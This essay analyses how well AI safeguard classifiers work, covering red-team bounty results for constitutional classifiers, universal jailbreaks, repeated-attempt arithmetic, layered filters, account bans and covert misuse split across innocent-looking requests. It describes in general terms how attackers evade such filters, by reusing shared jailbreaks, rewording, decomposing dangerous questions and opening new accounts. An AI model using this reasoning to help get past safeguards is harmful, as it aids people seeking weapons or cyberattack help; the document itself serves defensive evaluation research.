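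*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) drops the assumption that both sides calculate perfectly. In its model, citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around Tsebelis's rates. In smaller ones, chance eventually leads to everybody offending or nobody offending. The crime-free outcome is more likely when penalties are either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they are intermediate.

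That effect disappears when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens. The population then ends up either free of crime or with everyone offending, depending on how common crime was at the start. Surprisingly, everyone ends up offending when crime starts out rare. Both outcomes are permanent only because the model's citizens never try anything that no one else is doing. Bolton and Hand observe that new criminals constantly appear, so a real population would be unlikely to stay free of crime.

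These games usually also assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, which Naveiro and colleagues consider unrealistic in security. In their approach, the defender considers many possible sets of payoffs and beliefs for the attacker, works out the best attack for each, and uses the results to forecast how likely different attacks are. The forecast depends on the defender's guesses about the attacker, but it makes the uncertainty explicit.

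For AI safeguards, the game's most important assumption is that the authority inspects less when offending falls. An automatic classifier checks every request, however little misuse there is. If every offender in the example faced an inspection, offending would be unprofitable whenever recall exceeded 5%, and a higher penalty would deter more people. The game applies better to the parts of a safeguard that are more burdensome for a developer, such as employing human investigators and blocking some harmless requests. A developer that sees little misuse may do less of both, and misuse may then return.

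### Why the best threshold may be random

Launderers could keep each deposit below $10,000 because everybody knew the limit. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, show that a defender facing an attacker who can adapt should generally choose the threshold at random. If the threshold is fixed, the attacker does as much as possible without reaching it, which gives the defender a reason to lower it and the attacker a reason to adjust again.

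In one of their examples, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, gains 1 for each hit and loses 120 if detected. Ordinary users access the target about 20 times on average. The defender flags anyone whose count reaches a threshold drawn at random from a range, and nearly every threshold in that range has a probability of 1/120. Within this range, each extra hit gains the attacker 1 but raises the chance of detection by 1/120, for an average loss of 120 × 1/120 = 1. The gain and loss cancel out, so the attacker no longer has a best place to stop just below the threshold.

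The attacker's best response is to imitate ordinary users, but only in the more rewarding part of ordinary users' range of hits. Within that part, the attacker chooses each number of hits in proportion to how often ordinary users reach it. At each of those numbers, the defender then loses as much from false alarms as it gains from catching attackers.

This result assumes that attackers keep their reward even if the defender detects them. Dritsoula and colleagues say this assumption fits fake news or malicious apps, which do harm before anyone removes them, but not a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it. It therefore doesn't fit a safeguard classifier that refuses a dangerous request. It better fits a later search of stored conversations, when the user already has the answer and the remaining penalty is a ban.

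A developer could randomly vary how suspicious an account must look before a person reviews it. The developer should keep each account's threshold the same for some time, so that users can't avoid review just by trying again. Random thresholds mean that two people who behave identically may get different treatment, which would be hard to justify to a legitimate user who lost an account.

### When flagged traffic falls

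Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a model each week and its classifier catches 950. Some months later, confirmed catches have halved to 475 a week. The table compares three explanations for the drop, and assumes that people who leave go to a model with no safeguards.

| | Harmful requests to this model | Caught | Missed | Answered by another model | Total answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
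| Deterrence: half give up | 500 | 475 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Displacement: half go elsewhere | 500 | 475 | 25 | 500 | 525 |
| Evasion: recall falls to 47.5% | 1,000 | 475 | 525 | 0 | 525 |

The developer sees 475 catches in all three cases, but total harm has either halved or risen more than tenfold. The number of flags would be even less informative than confirmed catches, because most flags are false alarms when misuse is rare.

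To check for evasion, the developer has to look at traffic the classifier did not flag. It can run a newer classifier, built on different methods, over stored conversations from before and after the fall, and it can have people read a random sample. If harmful requests are one in 100,000 overall but all concern biology, which makes up 1% of traffic, reviewers who sample only biology conversations would need to read about 1,000 to find each case, rather than 100,000. Sampling this way would still miss a user who had disguised a biology question as something else, which is a likely form of evasion. New red-team tests offer a separate check, since a fall in the classifier's measured recall on them would make evasion more plausible.

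Account histories can help separate deterrence from the other two explanations. A user who stops asking after one refusal and carries on with ordinary work has probably given up on that request or taken it elsewhere. A user who keeps sending reworded questions on the same subject is probably trying to get past the classifier.

A single developer cannot see whether the misuse it blocks moves elsewhere. UK Finance can see fraud shift from one type to another because it combines figures from many banks. Its members also shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025. AI companies would need a similar way to pool confirmed cases, but this would not cover models that people run on their own computers. Reports from victims and police could fill part of the gap for cyberattacks and scams, where the harm is visible. A planned biological attack might leave no such evidence until it was too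 late to prevent.

Introducing a safeguard in stages would give stronger evidence of its effect on behavior. A developer could first apply it to a random half of accounts and compare what the two groups do next. The comparison would miss any deterrence from publicity, because people in both groups would have heard about the safeguard.

### Attackers who never try

A filter protects more than its recall suggests when the prospect of failure stops people from trying. Let V be the value of a dangerous answer to the person who wants it, c the cost of an attempt (including any work needed to disguise the request) and p the penalty for a caught attempt. A single attempt is worthwhile if:

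(1 − r) × V > c + r × p

Suppose recall is 95%, an attempt costs 1 and the answer is worth 1,000 to the user. The expected gain is 5% of 1,000, or 50. If failure only brings a refusal, the attempt is worthwhile. If a caught user also loses an account worth 60, the expected cost rises to 1 + 0.95 × 60 = 58, and the user is better off not trying. A more determined person, for whom the answer is worth 10,000, expects to gain 500 and tries anyway.

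With 100 people of the first kind and one of the second, we would expect about five successful requests if the population stayed fixed. If the 100 stay away, we would expect 0.05, about a hundredth as many. But the one person still trying may be both harder to catch and more dangerous than the others, like a well-prepared spy facing a polygraph.

The calculation also depends on what people believe about recall and penalties. Bolton and Hand point out that many new criminals don't know which detection methods have worked in the past, and so commit frauds that those methods can identify. They advise keeping earlier tools alongside the latest ones.

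The same advice applies to a classifier trained to recognise an old jailbreak. If it has caught nothing for months, people may have forgotten the technique, or they may have stopped using it because it no longer works. Testing the classifier on the old jailbreak would confirm that the classifier still works, but only removing it would show whether anyone would try the jailbreak again.

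## Repeated attempts, shared jailbreaks and layered filters

A user can try again within seconds of a chatbot's refusal, so the chance that one attempt succeeds may matter less than the chance that at least one of a thousand does. If errors are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make the next more likely, the second chance can be calculated from the first. Jailbreaks violate this assumption because a technique that works once tends to work again, and other people can copy it.

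### At least one success

If p is the miss rate per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a filter with 99.9% recall has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

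The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied what happens when some requests are much harder to get answered than others. They repeatedly ran three automated attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests.

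They give each request its own success rate and assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests unanswered after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests are nearly impossible to get answered. In one simulation, α is 0.4 and the average success rate on a single attempt is 9%. If every request had exactly that rate, 100 attempts would leave about one request in 14,000 unanswered. Because the rates vary, 100 attempts leave about 26% unanswered and 1,000 attempts leave 11%. Applying the average success rate to every request can therefore greatly overstate what repeated attempts achieve.

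Testers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how often repeated attempts succeed. If they try each request 100 times and put its observed success rate into the formula, a request that failed every time gets a rate of zero. The formula then predicts that it will never succeed, although its true rate may be one in 500. When Feng and colleagues used this method to predict success within 1,000 attempts, its predictions were too low by 12 percentage points on average. Their own method was off by 1.7 points.

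The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who tested each attack once would have worried more about the one that was less effective over fifteen attempts.

### Two filters with the same miss rate

In these experiments, nobody learned anything from a success. To see how much that matters, suppose a developer tests two filters on 10,000 harmful requests. Filter A misses 1% of them at random. Filter B misses every request that uses one technique and catches everything else. Requests using that technique make up 1% of the test set. Each filter misses 100 requests, so both have a recall of 99%.

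Suppose someone wants answers to eight dangerous questions. Each answer takes 100 attempts on average against filter A, so all eight take 800. Against filter B, a person who picks techniques at random also needs about 100 attempts for the first answer, but only one for each of the other seven, or about 107 in total. If that person shares the working technique with 99 others, each of them needs eight attempts. All 100 people together need about 900 attempts against filter B and 80,000 against filter A.

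Filter B does stop everyone who never learns the technique, no matter how often they try. The developer can also close the gap by training the filter on that one technique, whereas filter A's misses have nothing in common to train on. Which filter protects better depends largely on whether the developer learns of the gap before the people who want dangerous help do.

Real safeguards have gaps like filter B's. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most dangerous requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, compares it to a "reusable key". In another FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

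Developers often do block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report, therefore adapted published ideas instead of copying prompts. They also tried to avoid counting one idea many times. If testers find ten working jailbreaks, these could be ten separate gaps or ten versions of one. The report measures the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of components they share, divided by the number of different components in the pair. For ten equally effective jailbreaks whose overlap is 0.5 for every pair, its formula gives:

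effective number = 10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) = 1.8

So the ten count as fewer than two. Timm and colleagues use this correction to raise their estimate of how much effort finding a jailbreak would take. That use is debatable, because similarity among the successes doesn't change how long someone drawing candidates at random from the same pool will wait for one. The effective number is more useful as a rough count of the gaps a developer has to close.

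### Four versions of one safeguard

Cunningham and colleagues' study of Constitutional Classifiers++ looks directly for reusable techniques. Its classifiers learn from artificial examples, which a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The newer study compares four systems for blocking weapons-related requests to Claude:

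- The last-generation system has one classifier for the request and another for the reply.
- The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the request, so it can notice harm that neither reveals alone.
- The two-stage cascade has a small classifier read everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
- The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe of the model's internal activations.

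Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions and asked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model that had no safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

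| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

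Four of the 13 attacks on the last-generation system got it to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody in the programme got all eight answers from that system.

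Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% under one attack on the older design and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce capability less.

The production system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment usually scores live traffic without acting on it, so users have no refusals to react to. Anthropic calls the result an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which refused an extra 0.38% of traffic. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused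 less than the final one. The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by more than 95%.

### When attackers' queries are the denominator

The numerator of the 0.005 per thousand rate counts techniques, and a single technique can produce any number of harmful answers. It also leaves out attacks that got answers to five questions or fewer. The rate therefore does not mean that the production system lets through one harmful request in 200,000.

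The denominator counts nearly everything the red-teamers sent, including early experiments and slight variations on failed prompts. Cunningham and colleagues excluded only users for whom the classifier refused 5% of queries or fewer, since some people might have joined to use the model for free. Red-teamers sent the production system about 114 queries per hour of work, so programs probably generated many of them. If the red-teamers had sent twice as many useless variations, the vulnerability rate would have halved without the system becoming any safer.

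The rate is better suited to comparing systems, if the attackers work in much the same way each time. Even then, the counts are small. At the last-generation system's rate, attackers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. A difference that large in their favour would arise by chance only about one time in twenty, so it is fairly good evidence that the newer designs are harder to break.

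Anthropic also changed the rules for the cascade and the production system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, so the table probably understates the improvement.

### When testers find nothing

Surgeons face a similar problem when estimating the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, and n is more than about 30, its probability is at most 3/n with 95% confidence.

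The rule follows from the arithmetic of repeated attempts. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

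Finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries to the production system would put the rate below one in 66,000. But the rule requires independent trials, and one person's hundredth variation on a failed idea is hardly a new trial, so it may be better to count people. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to attack an early version of the classifiers, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Even if all 405 made a serious attempt, the success rate could still be as high as 0.74% under the rule, or 74 people in a population of 10,000 with similar skills and persistence.

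The rule also doesn't cover people with greater skill. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. With 569,000 queries, the rule would put the rate of such jailbreaks below one in 190,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failed attempts in the programme were evidence about its own participants, not about these experts.

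In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a pool of known components and tried them on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 18 (1.8%) were universal in at least one domain. When experts chose the combinations from the same pool, 231 of 500 (46%) were. A tester who had tried only 50 random combinations would have had a 40% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks, and would then have concluded from the rule of three that the success rate was below 6%.

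The same report uses the rule for models on which it found no universal jailbreak, including Claude Fable 5. It concludes with 95% confidence that if one exists, finding it would cost an attacker at least $14,200. This bound applies to someone who searches the same pool in the same way. The tests left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses.

In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a drug harmed none of 3,000 patients, the upper bound on its rate of harm is one in 1,000, but if only 60 of those patients were over 80, the bound for that group is one in 20. A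 developer could likewise report a separate bound for red-teaming attempts made by experts.

Treating 3/n as the best estimate can also cause problems. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such a bound may backfire when people use it in later decisions, and that they should instead combine the data with whatever else they know. For jailbreaks, that includes the report in Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, that the UK AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took hours rather than minutes. A developer whose red-teamers find nothing should therefore still think a universal jailbreak probably exists.

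### What a second filter adds

Developers often respond to imperfect filters by adding more of them. Sharma and colleagues compare the result to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that few holes go all the way through the stack. Adding filters helps less when they miss the same requests.

Suppose two filters each miss a share m of harmful requests, either one can block a request, and a share j gets past both. If their misses are independent, j is m². The correlation between their misses, ρ, measures how far j exceeds that:

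ρ = (j − m²) / (m × (1 − m))

The bottom of the fraction is the largest possible excess, which occurs when the two filters miss exactly the same requests. Rearranging gives:

j = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

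Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter misses 100. A second filter with 90% recall would catch 90 of those if its errors were independent of the first filter's, but the correlated one catches only 45. The correlated filter's recall is 90% on all harmful requests but 45% on those the first filter misses, which are the only ones where it is needed.

Making the filters less alike can therefore help more than improving each one. Reducing the correlation between their misses from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts joint misses from 5.5% to 1.9%. Halving each filter's miss rate from 10% to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.5, cuts joint misses only to 2.6%.

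Two classifiers built from similar language models and trained on the same examples are likely to share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. At the same refusal rate, averaging the probe's score with the external classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers. They chose the best weights for the averages on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

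That comparison used saved jailbreaks, but an attacker who adapts will look for requests that beat both filters. If 5.5% of a saved collection gets past two filters because of one shared technique, that technique may soon account for most new attempts. A low correlation on old attacks is encouraging but, like high recall on old attacks, it may not hold for new ones.

Layers can also share a fault unrelated to classification. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the classifier correctly flagged the replies to one red-teamer's apparent universal jailbreak, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after each flag. A recall test would have counted each of these replies as caught.

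Error rates also depend on how the layers are arranged. In a cascade, the second stage receives only what the first stage escalates, so it can't catch a request the first stage misses. If each stage independently misses 10% of harmful requests and both must flag a request to block it, 19% get through, which is worse than either filter alone. The first stage therefore needs very high recall, while its false alarms matter little. Cunningham and colleagues set their cascade's small classifier to flag the vast majority of their saved attacks. When either filter can block a request alone, the false alarms add up, so two filters that each stop 0.1% of harmless requests may together stop nearly 0.2%.

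### When each attempt risks a ban

The formula for repeated attempts leaves out the consequences of failure, but a developer can close the accounts of people who keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, the chance of making 50 attempts without being banned is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

Bans can outweigh a great deal of persistence. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a ban, and otherwise ends in a plain refusal. The chance of succeeding before being banned is 0.1 / (0.1 + 5), or about 2%, compared with 63% for someone who can make 1,000 attempts freely. Red-teamers in a bounty programme have permission to attack, but at a 5% risk per query, their 198,000 queries would have used up roughly 9,900 accounts on the production system. The vulnerability rate could therefore make the system look weaker than it would be against a criminal with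 one account.

The benefit shrinks quickly if new accounts are easy to open. Each account in this example lasts about 20 attempts, so 50 accounts provide about 1,000 attempts and bring the chance of success back to 63%. The protection then depends on how much an account costs and on any identity or payment checks the user has to pass. An attacker can also move to another company's model.

Bans also work better against people searching for a jailbreak than against people using one, because the classifier doesn't flag requests that use a working jailbreak. The person who discovers a technique may lose dozens of accounts, but anyone who learns it afterwards can ask eight questions from a new account with almost no risk of a ban, unless the developer later finds the conversations by other means.

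A ban rule has to tolerate some false alarms, and these are not independent either. Suppose a developer closes any account that gets three flags in a week. An ordinary user who sends 100 requests a week, with a false positive rate of 0.05%, would reach three flags about once in 50,000 weeks. A virologist who sends the same number, and whose legitimate work triggers the filter 3% of the time, would reach three flags in more than half of weeks. Staff would have to review such accounts before closing them, or verify virologists in advance.

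Researchers who look for jailbreaks in order to report them face the same risk. Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protection for security research may not clearly apply. If the threat of a ban stops these researchers from reporting what they find, a developer with a filter like B may not hear about the gap until many other people are using it.

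## Harm without a fixed list: deciding what counts as a positive

The calculations so far have assumed that somebody can sort requests into harmful and harmless ones. In medicine, a pathologist can usually confirm a diagnosis by examining tissue, and in card fraud, the cardholder can say whether they made the payment. A question about a virus or a software flaw may come from someone who wants to do damage or someone who wants to prevent it, and often nothing in the question shows which. The assumption holds only if there is a stable rule for classifying each request based on the request itself.

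Such a rule can fail for four reasons. The right label may depend on who is asking. The harm may come from many requests that are each innocent on their own. The harm may be of a kind nobody had listed when the developer trained the classifier. Or the classifier may judge the wrong unit, such as a message or a video clip, when the harm depends on what happens next.

### The same words from different people

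*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models about security, points out that the same model may polish a scammer's phishing email and draft a reply for someone who wants to waste the scammer's time. Those two requests read differently, but a consultant who attacks a company's network with its permission and a criminal breaking into the same network may ask for exactly the same code.

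If two groups send identical text, a classifier that reads only the text must flag the same share of each. Its recall equals its false positive rate at every threshold, so catching 90% of the criminals' requests means blocking 90% of the consultants' too. Its precision equals the base rate, which is what a developer would get by flagging requests at random. More training data would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the groups apart.

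People who build tests face the same difficulty. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), researchers gathered 300 candidate cybersecurity requests, and three experts reviewed each one independently. The experts then settled the labels by discussion, because the right label often depended on operational detail and on whether the person had permission, which many requests left unclear. The final set has 50 benign requests, 50 high-risk ones and 50 ambiguous ones, for which either limited help or a refusal would be reasonable.

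If a classifier flags 48 of the high-risk requests, 30 of the ambiguous ones and 2 of the benign ones, its precision and recall depend on how the tester counts the ambiguous group.

| Ambiguous requests | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful | 78% | 4% | 97.5% |
| Count as harmless | 96% | 32% | 60% |
| Left out | 96% | 4% | 96% |

Leaving out ambiguous requests makes the classifier look best overall, but those are the requests on which a developer most needs to know how it behaves.

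### Harm spread over many requests

In January 2025 an attacker detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports, the attacker had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Fraudsters applying for remote jobs under false identities have asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. No rule applied to a single message could label these requests correctly.

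Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and set out to measure the problem. They wanted questions that a weak model without safeguards would get wrong, that a well-guarded model would refuse, and that a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. Otherwise a test could not show whether the guarded model had given a misuser anything new. Of 4,800 candidates written by a language model, only 50 biology questions passed every filter, along with some on cybersecurity.

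When the researchers put the biology questions to GPT-5 directly, they got 1.3% right, because the model refused nearly all of them. When they spread each question over several innocent-looking ones, they got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers were probably guesses, and an answer counted as right if it matched the one several strong models agreed on.

Brown and colleagues then compared detectors that read single messages with detectors that follow an account. They used the same kind of accuracy index as in the polygraph example, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A message-level filter trained on similar attacks scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks but 0.76 on these scattered requests. The account-level version kept up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from a user's history and had a language model judge them together. This raised the index only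 from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one, presumably because the larger model was better at connecting the messages.

An index of 0.86 is still well below what a developer would need to ban people automatically. If the scores of misusers and ordinary users followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary accounts would catch about 21% of misusers. With one misuser in every 10,000 accounts, it would raise more than 400 false alarms for each misuser caught. Brown and colleagues also found that false alarms rose considerably when harmful messages made up only a small part of an account's activity. The method requires all of a person's requests to be on one account.

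The researchers labelled each message in this benchmark harmful if they had derived it from a question that guarded models refused, and harmless if they had derived it from one that the models answered. Two messages with much the same wording could therefore have opposite labels. The researchers knew where each message came from because they had generated it, but a developer reading live traffic would have to guess.

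### Kinds of harm that nobody listed

In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions, despite years of research and the success of similar methods in spam filtering and product recommendation. Their main answer was that learning algorithms are much better at recognising things similar to their training examples than things that are new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but researchers had trained many intrusion detectors only on normal traffic and wanted them to find new kinds of attack.

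A detector of that kind flags whatever doesn't resemble its examples. This works in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal. Real networks constantly produce traffic that is odd but harmless, so the detector raises many false alarms. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between finding that something is unusual and knowing that it is bad. A company may forbid activity that a university allows, and traffic data alone can't show which policy applies.

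Most safeguard classifiers are more like the spam filter, because developers train them on examples of harms they have already identified. By Sommer and Paxson's reasoning, these classifiers should be reasonably good at catching variations on those harms. But a test built from the same list of harms doesn't measure how well they catch harms outside it. Recall for an unlisted harm is undefined rather than low, because the test contains no examples of it.

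Lists of harms grow over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, describes new classifiers for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and for work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. Recall measured on a biological weapons test could not have included such requests as misses, however harmful they were.

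A developer who instead flags anything unfamiliar will also flag harmless requests, because people bring new tasks to chatbots every day, much as they send odd traffic over networks. Sommer and Paxson advised designers to keep the scope narrow and to specify exactly which attacks a detector should find. That makes error rates meaningful again, but it leaves other attacks to other defences.

### A correct label on the wrong unit

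A deepfake is an AI-generated imitation of a person's face or voice. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) argues that tests of deepfake detectors use the wrong unit for claims about fraud. A detector may correctly classify a clip as synthetic but fail to prevent the fraud, because the victim has already sent the money or ignores the warning. Fraud can also fail without a detector. An attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive failed because the person receiving the call asked a question that tested shared knowledge.

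They propose scoring the whole scenario, including who is talking, what the caller asks for and when the other person must decide. The attack prevention rate is the share of attack scenarios that end without the harmful action. The benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate scenarios that proceed without unnecessary interruption. To measure what a defence adds, a tester subtracts the attack prevention rate of a comparison group without it from the rate with the defence.

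If a detector recognises 95 of 100 fraudulent video calls, its recall is 95%. Suppose the warning comes too late in 20 of those 95 calls, the victim ignores it in another 15, and the five unrecognised calls all succeed. The attack prevention rate is then 60%. If 40 of the 100 calls would have failed without the detector, it has added only 20 percentage points.

Ho and colleagues have not tested their framework, and they acknowledge that annotators might not agree on the signs of deception it relies on. It would also be hard to apply to the most serious misuse of language models, because a person who gets help with a weapon may not use that help for months, and the developer would not see it happen. A fraud scenario is easier to judge because it has a clear end, when the victim pays or refuses.

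It can be as hard to decide what counts as a detection as what counts as harm. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a system they had built to protect AI agents from malicious text in the agents' tools. The system can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. Recall counts each malicious request as either caught or missed, so someone has to decide whether a referral counts as caught. The table gives the results for one configuration.

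| | Referrals count as catches | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught, out of 3,479 | 3,297 | 28 |
| Recall | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 1,521 | 178 | 23 |
| False positive rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |

The system referred 68.5% of the test requests to a person. That share would be lower in ordinary traffic, because about 70% of the test requests were malicious, but the system also referred about 10% of the harmless ones.

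The protection a user would get depends on the people who read the referrals, so neither recall figure describes it. If they stopped 90% of the malicious requests sent to them, overall recall would be about 85%, but it would be 0.8% if they were too busy to read any and the requests went ahead. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tried having a language model review some of the uncertain cases. The model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, which raised recall on the stricter count to 42.28% and left the more generous figure at 94.77%.

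The same question arises when Anthropic's Fable models pass a flagged request to a less capable model. The fallback counts as a catch if the second model's answer is harmless, but it is closer to a miss if that answer is still enough to do damage.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

After restoring public access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity work that its classifiers are meant to distinguish. In the table below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.

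| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
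| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk dual-use work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The classifier can't verify either of these, so it blocks both kinds of work. Defenders also regularly carry out some of the prohibited activities, which Anthropic blocks because of the harm these activities could do.

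The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless, to keep the safety margin. Anthropic explains that, with this margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Whether a block inside the margin is an error depends on which requests count as positives. Suppose the classifier blocks 1,000 requests, of which 50 are prohibited, 250 are high-risk dual use, 400 are low-risk dual use and 300 are benign. Precision is 5% if only prohibited requests count as positives, 30% if high-risk dual use also counts, and 70% if low-risk dual use counts as well. If the developer set the margin knowing it would cover all 1,000 requests, one could call every block correct and put precision at 100%.

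Anthropic's use of "false positive" is not quite consistent. It calls blocks of benign work false positives that form part of the safety margin, but its system card for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". A refusal to help an administrator with a harmless script is a false positive by the ordinary meaning of harm, but it may be a correct block by the system card's definition, because Anthropic meant the margin to cover such requests.

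An engineer checking whether a classifier follows its instructions needs labels based on what the developer intended. Someone estimating how much harm the classifier prevents, or how much useful work it obstructs, needs labels based on the requests' actual consequences. Precision calculated from the developer's intentions doesn't measure those effects.

The same ambiguity affects misses. The technique that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 got past a block, so it caused a miss if a positive is anything the developer meant to block. If the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the miss was nearly harmless, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

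### When the line moves

Some of these labels can change without any change in the request. Fable 5 was supposed to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. If a competitor released a model that could find a particular flaw, looking for that flaw would move from high-risk to low-risk dual use. This approach sensibly reflects what a misuser gains, but labels assigned to a test set in July may be wrong by September.

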